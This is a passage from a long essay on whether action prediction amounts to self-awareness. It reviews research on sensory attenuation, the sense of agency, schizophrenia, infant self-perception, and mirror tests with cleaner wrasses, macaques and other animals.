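A gradualist could even accept the shared-ancestry hypothesis, since if self-awareness evolved gradually, we would expect a distant ancestor to have had a simple ability that some of its descendants later extended. Kohda and colleagues also describe two stages, in which private self-awareness followed the much older public kind in early vertebrates. They disagree with de Waal mainly about whether mirror tests reveal the differences between living species.

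Kohda and colleagues' terms make the second stage sound more advanced than it may be. They call it private self-awareness because the image of the fish's face is in its mind, but Morin counts physical appearance as a public aspect of the self. Morin's distinction is about what an animal is aware of, while theirs is about how it is aware of it. A fish could have a mental image of its own face without being aware of any of its own emotions or goals.

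### How a smooth change can produce a new ability

Gallup's threshold and de Waal's gradual evolution can both be real. Imagine an animal that predicts when it will see the effects of its own movements. It treats a movement as its own doing if the movement comes within a certain margin of the predicted time. Its reflection always moves on time, but a companion that copies it is 300 milliseconds late. If the margin is 550 milliseconds, the animal can't distinguish its reflection from the companion, and the same is true at 450 and at 350. At 250 it can. The animal's precision has improved in equal steps, but its ability to distinguish the two has changed only once. (In a real animal, errors would vary from one movement to the next, so the ability would appear over a narrow range of precision instead of at one point.)

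This doesn't yet meet Gallup's threshold, because an animal could notice that the image moves exactly when it does without concluding that it is seeing itself. Better predictions might never lead to that conclusion. The first of the two warehouse robots, for example, could predict every touch perfectly without representing itself. Explicit self-representation therefore seems to be different in kind from prediction, not just a more accurate form of it.

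A self-concept could still have evolved gradually. An ape's ancestors might have been able to think about other animals' weight before their own, and about their own weight before their own rank or hunger. Each step would have let them attribute one more property to themselves. The first and last of these animals would clearly differ, but there would be no obvious generation in which a self-concept appeared.

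### A discovery or a choice of words

Almost every author would label the same fly differently, even if they all agreed about what happens in its nervous system. De Waal would say that it has a self-concept, and Kohda and colleagues that it has public self-awareness if the ecological self counts as such. Morin would call it conscious but not self-aware, and Musholt would say that it uses self-related information. Established usage doesn't settle which label is right. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science reports that the mark test is widely accepted as a practical measure of self-awareness, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenological Approaches to Self-Consciousness* holds that self-consciousness in the most basic sense does not begin with recognising oneself in a mirror, because it is present in every experience.

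Some choices of words are nevertheless better than others. Biologists call whales mammals because whales share their ancestry and much of their anatomy with other mammals, although people who once called them fish were right about their shape and where they live. Similarly, there would be good reason to call action prediction the lowest grade of self-awareness if the higher grades developed from it or still depended on it. Researchers could look for evidence of this by checking whether people who lose the ability to predict the effects of their movements also have trouble recognising themselves, or whether children who predict more precisely pass the mark test earlier.

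Even if higher forms of self-awareness depend on action prediction, that alone would not make it a simple form of self-awareness. Speech depends on breathing, but breathing isn't a simple form of speech. The case would be stronger if action prediction performed part of the same function as the higher forms, for instance if an ape used the same model to predict how its arm will move and to work out that the arm in the mirror is its own.

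## Whether action prediction makes humans aware of themselves

Unlike apes and robots, people can say what they are aware of. If action prediction makes people self-aware, a woman whose brain has registered that she caused a touch should be aware that she caused it. Most of the research concerns the sense of agency, which is the experience or judgement of causing an action or its effect. This is only one kind of self-awareness, since people can also think about themselves while lying still, but it is the kind that action prediction seems most likely to produce.

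### Which parts of motor control reach awareness

In *Abnormalities in the awareness of action*, Blakemore, Wolpert and Frith (2002) asked which parts of the motor system a person is normally aware of. They wrote that the question had no clear answer yet and that their own answer was partly speculation.

| Part of the system | When a woman picks up a cup | Is she aware of it? |
|---|---|---|
| Desired state | Holding the cup without breaking or dropping it | Yes |
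| Motor commands | Each change in muscle contraction and grip force | No |
| Predicted state | Where her hand is about to be | Probably |
| Actual state | Where her hand is, and what it feels | Only to a limited extent |
| Result of the comparison | Whether the feeling matched the prediction | Not if she gets the cup |

They include the predicted state partly because of an experiment by the physiologist Benjamin Libet, in which people judged that they had started a movement about 80 milliseconds before it began. Their awareness therefore couldn't have come from sensory feedback. It could have come from a prediction, as Blakemore and colleagues suggest, but the timing would also fit awareness of the intention or the command.

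The last row is the biggest problem for the view that action prediction is already a basic form of self-awareness, because people seem to be unaware of the comparator's results when an ordinary action succeeds.

### Why self-produced touch feels weaker

The comparator's results may still affect what people feel. In an experiment that Blakemore and colleagues describe, participants moved a robotic arm with the left hand, which made a second arm stroke the right palm with a piece of foam. The experimenters secretly delayed the stroke by 0, 100, 200 or 300 milliseconds. None of the participants noticed a delay, but the longer it was, the more the stroke tickled, presumably because the prediction cancelled less of the sensation.

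In another test, described in *Divisive attenuation based on noisy sensorimotor predictions accounts for excess variability*, Shergill and colleagues used a motor to press on each participant's left index finger, then asked the participant to reproduce the force. Participants either pressed on the finger through a lever with their other hand or adjusted a control that set the motor's force. *Active inference, sensory attenuation and illusions* (Brown, Adams and colleagues, 2013) reports that they used more force when they pressed with their own hand than when they used the control, which suggests that their own push felt weaker than the motor's.

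This weakening, known as sensory attenuation, also appears in newer experimental settings. In 2025, *The roles of vision and proprioception in spatial tuning of sensory attenuation* reported a virtual reality experiment in which 50 participants compared the strength of two vibrations. The point at which the vibrations felt equal differed by 0.34 volts between when participants reached to touch themselves and when they kept still. The difference was statistically significant but small, about a third of a standard deviation.

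There is good evidence that prediction affects how strong a touch feels. *Predictions of bimanual self-touch determine the temporal tuning of somatosensory perception* describes earlier studies in which participants moved one hand towards the other while a device touched the lower hand. The touch felt weaker when participants expected their hands to meet, even if they missed, but not when they deliberately stopped short.

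But Brown and colleagues point out that subtracting a prediction can't explain every case in which a touch feels weaker. People also feel an experimenter's touches less strongly while they are moving, and up to 400 milliseconds before they move, although those touches can't be predicted from their motor commands. Brown and colleagues propose that the brain gives less weight to all sensory evidence from a body part that is about to move. On their theory, evidence that the body part is still would otherwise prevent it from moving. If they are right, a touch can feel weaker even if the brain hasn't classified it as self-caused.

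On either explanation, attenuation changes how a touch feels but does not necessarily make the person aware that they caused it. In the tickling experiment, the touch felt different to participants depending on how closely the stroke matched their own movement, but they did not know that the match was what had changed.

### Correcting a movement without noticing

*Forward Modeling Mediates Motor Awareness* (Carota, Desmurget and Sirigu, 2010) describes a 1998 experiment in which Pierre Fourneret and Marc Jeannerod tested whether people know how their own hands are moving. Participants tried to draw lines straight ahead on a graphics tablet. They couldn't see their hands, only a line in a mirror above the tablet, and on some trials the experimenters made this line veer left or right by up to 10 degrees. To make it look straight, participants had to move their hand at an angle in the opposite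 direction. They did so easily, but kept saying that their hand had moved straight ahead.

Larger deviations can also go unnoticed. In *Motor equivalence in motor awareness* (2026), Fasola, Betka and colleagues had 22 adults steer a cursor to a target, once with a joystick and once by leaning with the whole body. The cursor's path deviated by up to 30 degrees, and participants said whether it matched their own movement. They were equally likely to say yes or no at an average deviation of 26.8 degrees with the hand and 22.0 degrees with the body. *Cognitive Loading Affects Motor Awareness and Movement Kinematics but Not Locomotor Trajectories* (2014) found a lower threshold of 14.7 degrees for walking. The exact figure depends on the task. In the 2026 experiment, all participants adjusted their movements to compensate for the deviations, including ones they often failed to notice.

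These results also make it less likely that people are aware of what their forward models predict. When the line veered right, the participant's brain sent commands that moved her hand left, and a forward model working from those commands should have predicted that movement. If she had been aware of the prediction, she would have reported moving her hand left, but she reported the movement she had intended. Carota and colleagues conclude that people are mainly aware of what they want to do, and are unaware of the details of the movement as long as it achieves their goal. A defender of Blakemore and colleagues could reply that the model had learned to predict the line instead of the hand. Even then, the participant would have been aware of a prediction about the line while being wrong about how her own hand moved.

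However, the information about the hand was probably not lost. Carota and colleagues describe a related study in which a target jumped while participants were moving their eyes, so they corrected their reach without noticing. When they were later asked to repeat the movement, they reproduced the curve of their corrected reach. A person can therefore use accurate information about her own movement to guide her hand, and even to copy the movement later, without being aware that she made a correction. This fits Musholt's distinction between using self-related information and representing oneself.

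### Acting without feeling like the author

Some people with schizophrenia say that someone else is controlling their movements, a symptom called a delusion of control. Blakemore and colleagues quote a patient who said, "My fingers pick up the pen, but I don't control them." The patient usually intended the movement. *Accounting for the phenomenology and varieties of auditory verbal hallucination* (Wilkinson, 2014) gives the example of a woman who brushes her hair, as she had planned to, but claims that someone else is making her do it.

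Blakemore and colleagues suggest that such patients know what they want to do and that they have moved, but aren't aware of the predicted movement, so they don't experience themselves as starting the movement. A second problem, in how they form beliefs, leads them to attribute this strange experience to an outside force.

Several findings support the idea of a fault in prediction. Patients with delusions of control correct errors normally when they can see their hands, but fail to make the rapid corrections that depend on predicting where the hand will be. Healthy people feel their own touch as weaker than touch from outside, as do psychotic patients without these delusions or hallucinated voices, but patients with either symptom do not. People with schizophrenia also do better than healthy people at the force test, because their own push feels closer to its true strength. Brown and colleagues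 note that a better score is hard to explain as a general effect of illness or medication.

However, patients also mistake other people's actions for their own. In a 1997 experiment by Daprati and colleagues, participants saw either their own hand or another person's hand attempting the same movement. *Sense of agency for movements* (Christensen and Grünbaum, 2018) reports that patients with delusions or hallucinations tended to claim the other person's hand as their own. If faulty prediction simply made people's own actions seem foreign, these patients should have mistaken their own hand for someone else's. An imprecise prediction might explain both findings, since it would neither cancel the feeling of a patient's own touch nor reveal small differences between her hand and someone else's.

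These delusions are therefore some of the best evidence that action prediction contributes to the sense of agency, but much weaker evidence that self-awareness depends on it. The patient who said that he didn't control his fingers knew that they were his and that he was the one not controlling them. He could only have this delusion if he could already think about himself as himself. These patients also don't lose action prediction altogether. Their movements look normal, which led Frith and colleagues to propose in 2000 that the motor system still makes and uses accurate predictions, but that the patients aren't aware of them. If so, the same prediction can occur with awareness in one person and without it in another.

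### Whether the comparator produces the sense of agency

According to the simplest form of the comparator account, a person feels like the cause of an event when its predicted and actual effects match. Christensen and Grünbaum argue that researchers have used this account to explain two different senses of agency. The narrow sense concerns moving one's body, such as lifting a finger. The broad sense also includes outside effects, such as a doorbell ringing when the finger presses a button. A copy of a motor command might be enough to predict how the finger will feel, but predicting whether the button will ring a bell or switch on a light requires knowing what the button is connected to. Christensen and Grünbaum also argue that most experiments change the outside effects and so provide little evidence about the narrow sense.

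*Comparing Metacognitive Representations of Bodily and External Agency* (2026) reports an experiment that challenges the common assumption that people represent their movements and the effects of those movements in equivalent ways.

Christensen and Grünbaum propose that the motor command, or a copy of it, might produce the narrow sense of agency without any comparison. A match between prediction and sensation doesn't seem to be enough, because the comparator's remainder is zero both when a woman turns her head and the scene shifts as predicted, and when she sits still, predicts no shift and sees none. In the second case she doesn't feel that she is doing anything. Her brain must therefore use some other signal to register that she is moving, and the command is the obvious candidate.

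Researchers tried to create a false sense of agency with a machine that could lift a participant's finger. In the first experiment, nine people each completed 400 trials. They were told to lift their index finger when a green light came on and keep it still for a yellow one, and the machine lifted the finger on half the trials. Participants claimed to have moved on a yellow light when their muscles showed no activity in only 11 of the 3,600 trials. This is weak evidence against the comparator, because people who obeyed the yellow light may have sent no command and so had no prediction for the machine's movement to match.

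The second experiment partly answers this objection. Participants prepared to move one finger, then sometimes had to switch to another while the machine lifted the first. Christensen and Grünbaum again failed to produce the illusion. But they accept that nobody knows exactly when the brain generates the copy of a command, so a defender can say that a cancelled plan never produced one.

Other researchers think goals matter more than predictions. In *Goals rather than predictions determine the sense of agency* (2025), Schreiner, Neszmélyi and colleagues asked participants to hit a target on a screen by moving a pen on a tablet, with the cursor and their arm hidden. The target turned green for a hit or red for a miss, but the colour was sometimes false. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how responsible they felt for the colour.

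Suppose a participant just misses the target, but it turns green, the colour she intended. On the comparator account, her brain should have predicted a miss, so the green target should seem less like her doing. If the sense of agency depends on achieving the goal, she should feel responsible. In two experiments with 16 people each, ratings depended on whether participants achieved the goal. In the second, the statistical model's coefficient was 19.3 on the 100-point scale for getting the intended colour and 0.6 for getting the colour that matched the actual movement.

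The comparator account fits the ratings slightly better when the misses are larger. For misses of 80 to 120 pixels, the second coefficient rose to 6.9, though the first was still 19.2. Schreiner and colleagues argue that the size of the error made no difference, because adding it to their model didn't improve the fit. But they tested whether larger misses raised or lowered ratings overall. The comparator account predicts that larger misses should lower ratings after a green target and raise them after a red one, and these effects could cancel out. The experiments show that goals have the larger influence on these ratings, but they don't rule out a smaller influence from prediction, or the possibility that people simply like to take credit for success.

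Delusions of control are also a problem for the alternative. The woman brushing her hair achieves her goal but still denies that she is in control. If matching the goal were enough to make someone feel like the author of an action, she should feel that way.

One way to reconcile these findings is to divide the sense of agency in two, as Synofzik, Vosgerau and Newen proposed in 2008. *Working Memory as a Candidate Mechanism Linking Aging* (Nezu, Fujino and colleagues, 2026) reviews their account. A feeling of agency comes first and doesn't require concepts. It draws on many cues, including predictions, sensory feedback and how easily the person chose the action. A judgement of agency, such as "I did that", comes later and also depends on what the person knows and believes. A driver whose car swerves on ice might feel that something is wrong before she works out whether she caused it. On this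 account, the comparator is at most one source of the feeling, and it can't produce the judgement by itself.

The judgement of agency requires a person to represent herself as the cause, so it meets Musholt's standard, but it depends on much more than prediction. The feeling of agency is closer to the nonconceptual self-consciousness that Bermúdez defends. However, some researchers doubt that motor control produces a distinctive feeling. *The feeling of agency hypothesis* contrasts the popular view that it does with a simpler one, in which the comparator works mostly unconsciously and has no particular feeling attached to it.

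Defenders of the comparator can reply that Schreiner and colleagues measured judgements about an outside effect, whereas the comparator explains the feeling of moving. They can also say that the brain gives less weight to unreliable predictions. Nezu and colleagues accept that prediction is one of several contributors, and note that indirect measures such as attenuation often disagree with what people report. This is reasonable, but Schreiner and colleagues object that if defenders can set the weight of prediction to zero whenever it fails to matter, no experiment could count against them.

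The two sides also disagree about a patient known as GL, who can no longer feel where her limbs are. When she bent her finger in an experiment, she knew that she was moving, but according to Carota and colleagues she couldn't tell whether the movement was going as expected. This seems to show that people can be aware of acting without comparing a prediction with feedback. The philosopher Glenn Carruthers nevertheless argued in *Commentary on Synofzik, Vosgerau and Newen* (2009) that her case supports the comparator model. One possible defence is that she could still compare her intention with the predicted movement. Carruthers later acknowledged that researchers were growing uneasy about the model.

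A newer version of the model is closer to Blakemore and colleagues' original suggestion. *An integral forward model of agency experience in thought and action* (2025) describes how recent authors now treat the sense of agency as an awareness of the predictions themselves. If they are right, prediction can be part of a person's awareness of herself as an agent. But she is unaware of many of the predictions her brain makes, so prediction alone does not explain why she is aware of some of them.

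### Babies who watch their own legs

Babies can't report what they are aware of, so researchers infer what they can distinguish from where they look. In *Detection of Intermodal Proprioceptive-Visual Contingency as a Potential Basis of Self-Perception in Infancy*, Lorraine Bahrick and John Watson (1985) placed five-month-olds in front of two screens. One showed the baby's own legs live, and the other showed either another baby's legs or an earlier recording of the baby's own. The babies looked longer at the legs that didn't move with theirs. They did this even when they couldn't see their own legs directly, so they must have related the movements on the screen to something they felt or did. Three-month-olds had no clear preference as a group.

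Philippe Rochat and Rachel Morgan (1995), in *Spatial Determinants in the Perception of Self-Produced Leg Movements by 3- to 5-Month-Old Infants*, then showed babies two live views of their own legs. Both views matched the timing of the babies' movements, but one reversed left and right. The babies looked longer at the reversed view and kicked more while watching it, so they were sensitive to the direction of their movements as well as the timing.

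Neither experiment proves that the babies predicted anything from their motor commands, because they might have compared what they saw with the leg positions they felt through their joints and muscles. As with the crayfish's eye, an experimenter could check by moving the babies' legs for them.

The babies also may not have known that the legs on the screen were theirs. In *Self-Motion Holds a Special Status in Visual Processing* (Salomon, Szpiro-Grinberg and Lamy, 2011), adults looked for a target among several moving shapes and reported its colour, while they kept moving a computer mouse that secretly controlled one of the shapes. The 11 participants in the main analysis were right 80.4 percent of the time when they controlled the target and 71.3 percent when they didn't. Other participants who watched the same displays without controlling anything showed no such difference. Yet the participants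 who did better when they controlled the target said they were generally unsure which shape they controlled. If adults can process their own movements differently without recognising them as their own, babies might too.

In Western countries, children usually begin to pass the mark test between 18 and 24 months. In *Mirror Self-Image Reactions Before Age Two* (1972), Beulah Amsterdam described an early version in which experimenters put a spot of rouge on the side of the child's nose. Of the children aged 20 to 24 months, 65 percent recognised themselves. Culture can make a large difference. In *Cultural Variations in Children's Mirror Self-Recognition* (2011), Tanya Broesch and colleagues found that only two of 82 Kenyan children aged 18 to 72 months touched or removed the mark. Six-year-olds are clearly self-aware, so the age at which children pass the test is not necessarily the age at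 which they become self-aware.

Even by the Western figures, the toddlers who touched the mark were more than a year older than the five-month-olds who noticed when legs moved with their own. Sensitivity to self-caused movement is therefore not enough to pass the mark test. The gap might reflect two separate capacities, or a single capacity that takes a year to develop.

Part of the gap may come from differences between the tasks. Babies see their own legs every day but can't see their faces without a mirror, so a baby might know how its legs should look when it kicks and still not know how its face should look. To pass the mark test, the child must also notice the mark, care about it and reach for the right place. A baby could improve at each of these without acquiring a new kind of self-awareness.

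But the mark test seems to require the child to do something new with the match. A five-month-old only has to treat two moving images differently, while an 18-month-old uses what she sees in the mirror to learn something about her own face, and then acts on it. Better timing or a better sense of direction would make the first task easier, but wouldn't by itself lead her to touch her nose.

The gap is therefore slightly better evidence for two capacities than for one, though the first may help a child acquire the second. To test this, researchers would have to follow the same babies from five months to two years and control for general differences in learning and attention.

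## Whether mirror self-recognition needs more than matching movements

A chimpanzee that touches the mark on its brow has connected a spot in the mirror with a place on its own body. Some psychologists think it does this by matching the image's movements with its own, and so comes to use the image as a view of its body. Others think it compares the image with a mental picture of itself. If matching movements is enough, an animal might pass the mark test with little more than action prediction, and passing wouldn't show that it has a self-concept.

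### How matching could lead to the mark

The psychologist Robert Mitchell developed the matching account in the 1990s. He used the term kinesthetic-visual matching for the ability to match the felt movement of one's body to a movement one sees. At about the same time, Cecilia Heyes argued that an animal only has to tell sensory feedback from its own body apart from other sensory input, which it already does to avoid bumping into things. With a mirror, it learns to do the same with feedback that comes from an unusual place.

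On an account of this kind, a chimpanzee could find the mark in four steps:

1. It moves, and notices that the image moves at the same moment and in the same way.
2. It learns which part of the image goes with which part of its body, because one part of the image moves when it lifts a hand and another when it turns its head.
3. It sees a red spot on the image's brow.
4. It raises a hand and watches the reflected hand until that hand reaches the spot.

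When an animal watches the mirror and moves its hand until the reflected finger reaches the reflected mark, its real finger touches its own brow. A person moves a cursor to an icon in much the same way, by moving the mouse and watching the screen, and she doesn't have to think of the cursor as herself.

The chimpanzee could match its movements to those in the mirror by comparing what it sees with what it feels in its joints and muscles, as the babies who watched their own legs might have done. This wouldn't require predicting anything from its motor commands, so passing the mirror test is evidence of action prediction only if the animal uses its predictions to make the match.

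Many animals make unusual movements in front of a mirror, apparently to see whether the image follows. Researchers call this contingency testing. It makes sense on the matching account, because another animal might happen to turn its head at the same time but probably wouldn't turn upside down.

Gallup thinks that an animal must have a concept of itself before it can recognise its reflection. Thomas Suddendorf and David Butler think it needs only an expectation of what it looks like. An animal that has never seen its own face would most likely get this expectation from a mirror. It might therefore need to match movements while it learns what it looks like, but not afterwards. Because nothing in a photograph moves, photographs can test whether an animal that has learned its appearance can recognise itself without matching movements.

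### A fish that scrapes its throat

Most of the experiments on this question used the cleaner wrasse, a reef fish that eats parasites off other fish. Alex Jordan, one of the biologists involved, had mostly studied African freshwater fish called cichlids. The cichlids seemed to explore their reflections but never tried to remove a mark, according to Scientific American's *A Tiny Reef Fish Can Recognize Itself in a Mirror*. A wrasse has more reason to care about a small spot on the skin, and like many fish, it scrapes itself on rock or sand to remove irritants.

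Kohda, Hotta and colleagues (2019), in *If a fish can pass the mark test, what are the implications*, gave ten wild-caught wrasses a mirror. Seven attacked it at first, but the fighting stopped within a week. From the third to the fifth day, these seven made odd movements that the researchers had not seen before, such as dashing along the glass or approaching it upside down. They averaged about 36 of these movements an hour on two of those days. Most fish strongly preferred one kind, and wrasses that faced another fish through clear glass made no such movements. The researchers thought the movements met the usual criteria for contingency testing, but would not say for certain that the fish were examining an image of themselves.

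They then marked eight of the fish by injecting a brown gel under the skin, because paint does not stick to a fish's mucus. The mark was about the size and colour of a parasite. Four fish were marked on the side of the head, but some of these had already been scraping their faces, so only the four marked on the throat provided clear evidence. Three of those four scraped their throats when they could see the mirror, 37 times in all. None of the four did so before the marking, after an injection of colourless gel, or when they had the brown mark but a sheet covered the mirror.

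The individual results are unexpected if the fish learned about the mirror through their unusual movements. The one throat-marked fish that never scraped had made 52 such movements, the second-highest count. The fish that scraped most often, 16 times, was one of the three that had made hardly any. Four fish are too few to be conclusive, but these results don't support the idea that contingency testing leads to recognition.

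Reviewers disagreed about the paper, and the journal published it alongside a commentary by de Waal. The researchers concluded that the wrasse met the criteria of the mark test, but that this did not make it self-aware. In their interpretation, the fish took the reflection to show part of its own body but had no wider awareness of itself.

### Whether the fish felt the mark

De Waal objected that an injected gel is probably painful, or at least irritating. The colourless injection showed that a feeling in the throat was not enough to make a fish scrape, but the fish might have needed both the feeling and a visible spot. He also pointed out that scraping is a fixed movement in many fish. The wrasses scraped after seeing what may have looked to them like another fish with a parasite, so he doubted that this counted as exploring their own bodies.

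In 2022, Kohda and colleagues answered with a series of controls. New members of the laboratory repeated the original test with eight fish, and all eight scraped their throats at the brown mark, but only when they had a mirror. Six more fish received green, blue and brown marks at different times. Each mark was made with the same kind of gel in the same place, so the colours presumably felt much the same. All six fish scraped at the brown mark and none at the blue or green, so feeling a mark and seeing one is not enough to make the fish scrape.

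Perhaps the fish scrapes only if it feels something in its throat while it sees a parasite. To test this, the researchers put pairs of fish with brown throat marks in neighbouring tanks separated by clear glass, so that each could see the other's mark. None of the six scraped in two hours, although all had passed the mirror test. The researchers also injected the gel about 3 millimetres deep in another six fish, instead of less than 1 millimetre. These fish scraped about 2.5 times an hour without a mirror and 2.75 times with one. Wrasses evidently scrape at things they can feel, so the lack of scraping after a shallow injection suggests that it didn't bother them.

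These controls answer most of de Waal's objection, but they don't count against the matching account, because the mirror image, unlike the marked neighbour, moved exactly when the fish did. Kohda and colleagues themselves took the result to mean that this contingency is crucial for passing the test. In another control, they moved the mirror to the opposite end of the tank. This had made macaques aggressive again, but it didn't have that effect on six experienced fish. The researchers conceded that the fish might have got used to one particular stranger, wherever it appeared.

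The researchers marked nine wrasses that had never seen a mirror, and five of these scraped their throats within two hours of first seeing one. Gallup's two untrained chimpanzees had not touched their marks. The untrained wrasses scraped less often than the trained ones (0.44 times an hour compared with 2.36), but the researchers accepted that a sceptic could still use the result against their argument.

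Kohda and colleagues reported in their 2025 review that 37 of 38 wrasses had passed the mirror test with a brown mark. No other species has such a high pass rate in a sample of this size.

### Photographs

Kohda, Bshary and colleagues (2023), in *Cleaner fish recognize self in a mirror via self-face recognition like humans*, tested the matching account by showing photographs to wrasses, which defend territories and attack strangers. The researchers showed ten fish their own photograph and a stranger's before the fish had seen a mirror. After the fish passed the mark test, the researchers showed them four photographs, two of which combined one fish's face with another's body.

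| When | Photograph | Average attacks in 5 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Before the mirror | Its own | 24.5 |
| Before the mirror | A stranger's | 26.6 |
| After passing | Its own | 1.4 |
| After passing | Its own face on a stranger's body | 2.1 |
| After passing | A stranger's face on its own body | 19.0 |
| After passing | A stranger's | 20.2 |

The fish had learned something from the mirror, mainly about the face, that they could use when nothing moved. Matching movements during the test cannot explain this.

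A simpler explanation is that the fish had come to treat the face in the mirror as a familiar and harmless neighbour. Territorial fish tolerate a neighbour that stays where it belongs, but attack it if it disappears and then returns. Kohda and colleagues used this to test eight wrasses that had already passed the mirror test. After one day without seeing a neighbour, the fish attacked its face an average of 9.1 times in five minutes. After a day without the mirror, they attacked their own face 1.5 times. They attacked a stranger's face 17.5 times.

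The fish did not treat their own face like that of an ordinary neighbour, but the comparison was not quite fair, because they had lived with a mirror for several months and had known the neighbour for only a few days. The neighbour had also moved independently and fought back. A fish might therefore have attacked its own face less because that face was more familiar and predictable than any other.

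The best evidence comes from a photographic version of the mark test. The researchers took eight wrasses that had spent a week with a mirror but had never been marked, and showed each a photograph of itself with a brown spot painted on the throat. Six of the eight scraped their throats. None did so when the photograph was unmarked, or when it showed a marked fish they knew. The researchers had put nothing in the fish's own throats, so the scraping also can't be explained by the fish feeling a mark, which was de Waal's objection.

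The fish scraped their throats only 22 times in total, though, and one fish made 14 of those scrapes. Three of the six that passed scraped only once in an hour. Wrasses also scrape other parts of their bodies several times an hour for no obvious reason, so a few of the single scrapes could be chance, although no fish scraped its throat in either control. Another laboratory ought to repeat the experiment before anyone relies heavily on the result.

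Morin replied in 2023 with a letter, *Self-awareness in fish?* According to the 2025 review, he argues that a pass in the mirror test may indicate only public self-awareness, because an animal can match its movements to those of the image, and private self-awareness requires speech. Kohda and colleagues answer that matching cannot explain the photographs. They also think that a mental image of one's face is itself a mental state, so an animal without language can have private self-awareness. Their first point is a good reply about how the fish recognises the image, but the second depends on their own definition of "private", which differs from Morin's.

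### Size and speed

In *Cleaner fish with mirror self-recognition capacity precisely realize their body size*, Kobayashi, Kohda and colleagues (2024) studied 15 wild wrasses between 58 and 83 millimetres long and concluded that fish that recognise themselves have an accurate mental image of their own size. Size matters to wrasses because larger fish dominate smaller ones, and a female has to defend her territory against rivals of about her own size. The claim goes further than the group's earlier one about faces, because a fish could compare its own size directly with another fish's.

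Sogawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2025) revisited and reinterpreted the group's awkward result about untrained fish in *Rapid self-recognition ability in the cleaner fish*. They again marked nine wrasses that had never seen a mirror, then uncovered one the next morning and filmed the fish all day. Six scraped their throats within two hours, the quickest after about half an hour. At first, the fish approached the mirror, lined themselves up with their reflections and seemed to look back at them while swimming away. They began to scrape only after they had stopped doing this.

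The dashing and other odd movements that the group called contingency testing in 2019 and 2022 came later, mostly from the second day after the first scrape. Sogawa and colleagues now think a fish makes these movements when it has already recognised itself and is finding out how mirrors work. Three fish picked up bits of shrimp, carried them up and dropped them beside the mirror, then followed them down while touching the glass. If Sogawa and colleagues are right, this may explain why odd movements and scraping didn't go together in 2019.

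Sogawa and colleagues argue that recognition this fast means the fish must have been self-aware before they saw the mirror, because associative learning would take longer. This doesn't follow, because a fish that already predicts the effects of its movements might need only minutes to notice that an image fits its predictions. The ability it had beforehand would then be action prediction. The experiment also lacked untrained fish without marks, which the group had said in 2022 it needed to observe closely to interpret the behaviour of the marked ones.

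### Monkeys with implants, training and electrodes

Macaques are the best-known example of animals that fail the mark test, but some of them use mirrors to look at themselves. Rajala, Reininger and colleagues (2010), in *Rhesus Monkeys (Macaca mulatta) Do Recognize Themselves in the Mirror*, noticed this in monkeys that had head implants for brain recordings. Two of the monkeys would hold a mirror at the right angle with one hand and groom around the implant with the other, yet both failed the mark test.

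They then filmed five monkeys with implants, with and without black plastic over the mirror. The monkeys touched the implant area and their genitals nearly ten times as often with a small mirror as without it. A larger mirror provoked some threats and other social behaviour, but almost all of it ended by the close of the first session. Rajala and colleagues did not see monkeys without implants use mirrors this way. They suggest that the implant was a "super mark", striking enough to overcome the animals' habit of avoiding another monkey's gaze, or their lack of interest.

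De Waal counts this as another felt mark, since an implant is probably painful. He thinks that feeling and seeing something in the same place helps a monkey connect the reflection with its own body, a connection that apes make by sight alone. But the monkeys also examined their genitals, where they had no implant. The researchers first saw this in a monkey that was temporarily without its implant, which kept using the mirror but inspected its genitals instead of grooming the top of its head. Even if the implant first drew the monkeys to the mirror, they had learned to use it to inspect other parts of their bodies. Rajala and colleagues think that the monkeys learned the link between their own movements and those of the reflection, which is a version of the matching account.

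Other researchers have tried to teach macaques to pass the mirror test. De Waal describes a 2015 experiment in which Chang and colleagues made monkeys face a mirror, shone an irritating laser on their faces and gave them food for touching the spot. After thousands of trials, the monkeys touched dye marks on themselves that they saw in a mirror. They also touched marks on walls and on other monkeys, so they may only have learned to touch marks. Anderson and Gallup criticised such work for training the behaviour that is supposed to be evidence of recognition. De Waal agrees, and compares the result to a monkey trained to type a line from *Hamlet*. He says the same about a 1981 experiment with trained pigeons, which later researchers could not replicate.

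This criticism applies most strongly when experimenters reward the same response they later count as a pass. In 2017 Chang and colleagues reported that monkeys recognised themselves spontaneously after learning to connect positions in the mirror with the felt positions of their own bodies. This training gives the animal the match that Mitchell's account requires. If the monkey then inspects itself without any reward, it may have learned how to use the mirror rather than just how to produce the behaviour that counts as a pass.

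Bretas, Taoka and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Evidence of Mirror Self-Recognition in the Secondary Somatosensory Cortex of Macaque*, looked for such a match in the brain. For two weeks they touched a Japanese macaque and moved her limbs while she watched in a mirror. She then repeatedly touched a laser spot on her body, though she could see it only in the mirror and received no reward for touching it. The researchers recorded from 822 neurons in a region that combines touch with vision. Of the 124 that responded to something she saw, 36 responded to things she saw in the mirror. Thirty of these were sensitive to areas she could not see directly, such as the space near her back.

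Bretas and colleagues suggest that these neurons may carry out kinesthetic-visual matching, and accept that the neurons' activity doesn't prove conscious self-recognition. They studied only one monkey, and did not check whether the neurons responded this way before the training. The experiment is relevant to the difference between matching and prediction because the experimenters moved the monkey's arm for her, so she sent no command from which her brain could predict the movement. If the neurons were matching anything, they were probably matching what she saw with what she felt.

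### Dolphins, elephants and magpies

The claims for other large-brained animals rest on very few individuals. In the tests that Kohda and colleagues counted in 2022, one of three Asian elephants, two of five magpies and all four dolphins passed. Povinelli had found no self-recognition in Asian elephants in 1989, although they could use a mirror to find hidden food. In 2020 Soler and colleagues repeated the magpie test and found no evidence of self-recognition, so the magpie result is much weaker than it seemed in 2008.

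An elephant can touch a mark with its trunk, but dolphins, like fish, have no limb that can reach one, so researchers judged dolphins largely by how they turned in front of the mirror to expose the marked place. In 2019 Kohda and colleagues measured the wrasses' postures in a similar way, and asked why the same behaviour should count for a dolphin and not for a fish. De Waal, who helped to run the elephant test, answers that the experimenters marked the dolphins in many more places, and that the dolphins behaved in more varied ways, some of which nobody had seen away from a mirror. This is a reasonable answer about scraping, because a flexible response is better evidence than a fixed one. He doesn't address the photographs, because they came four years later.

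None of these tests shows whether the animals matched movements or recognised a face. Dolphins and elephants seem to go through a period of contingency testing before they pass, which suggests that they use matching at some stage. But an animal could use matching to learn that the image is itself, and then remember what it looks like. The published results for dolphins, elephants and magpies fit either account, and we won't know which is right until someone shows these animals photographs.

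### What a failure shows

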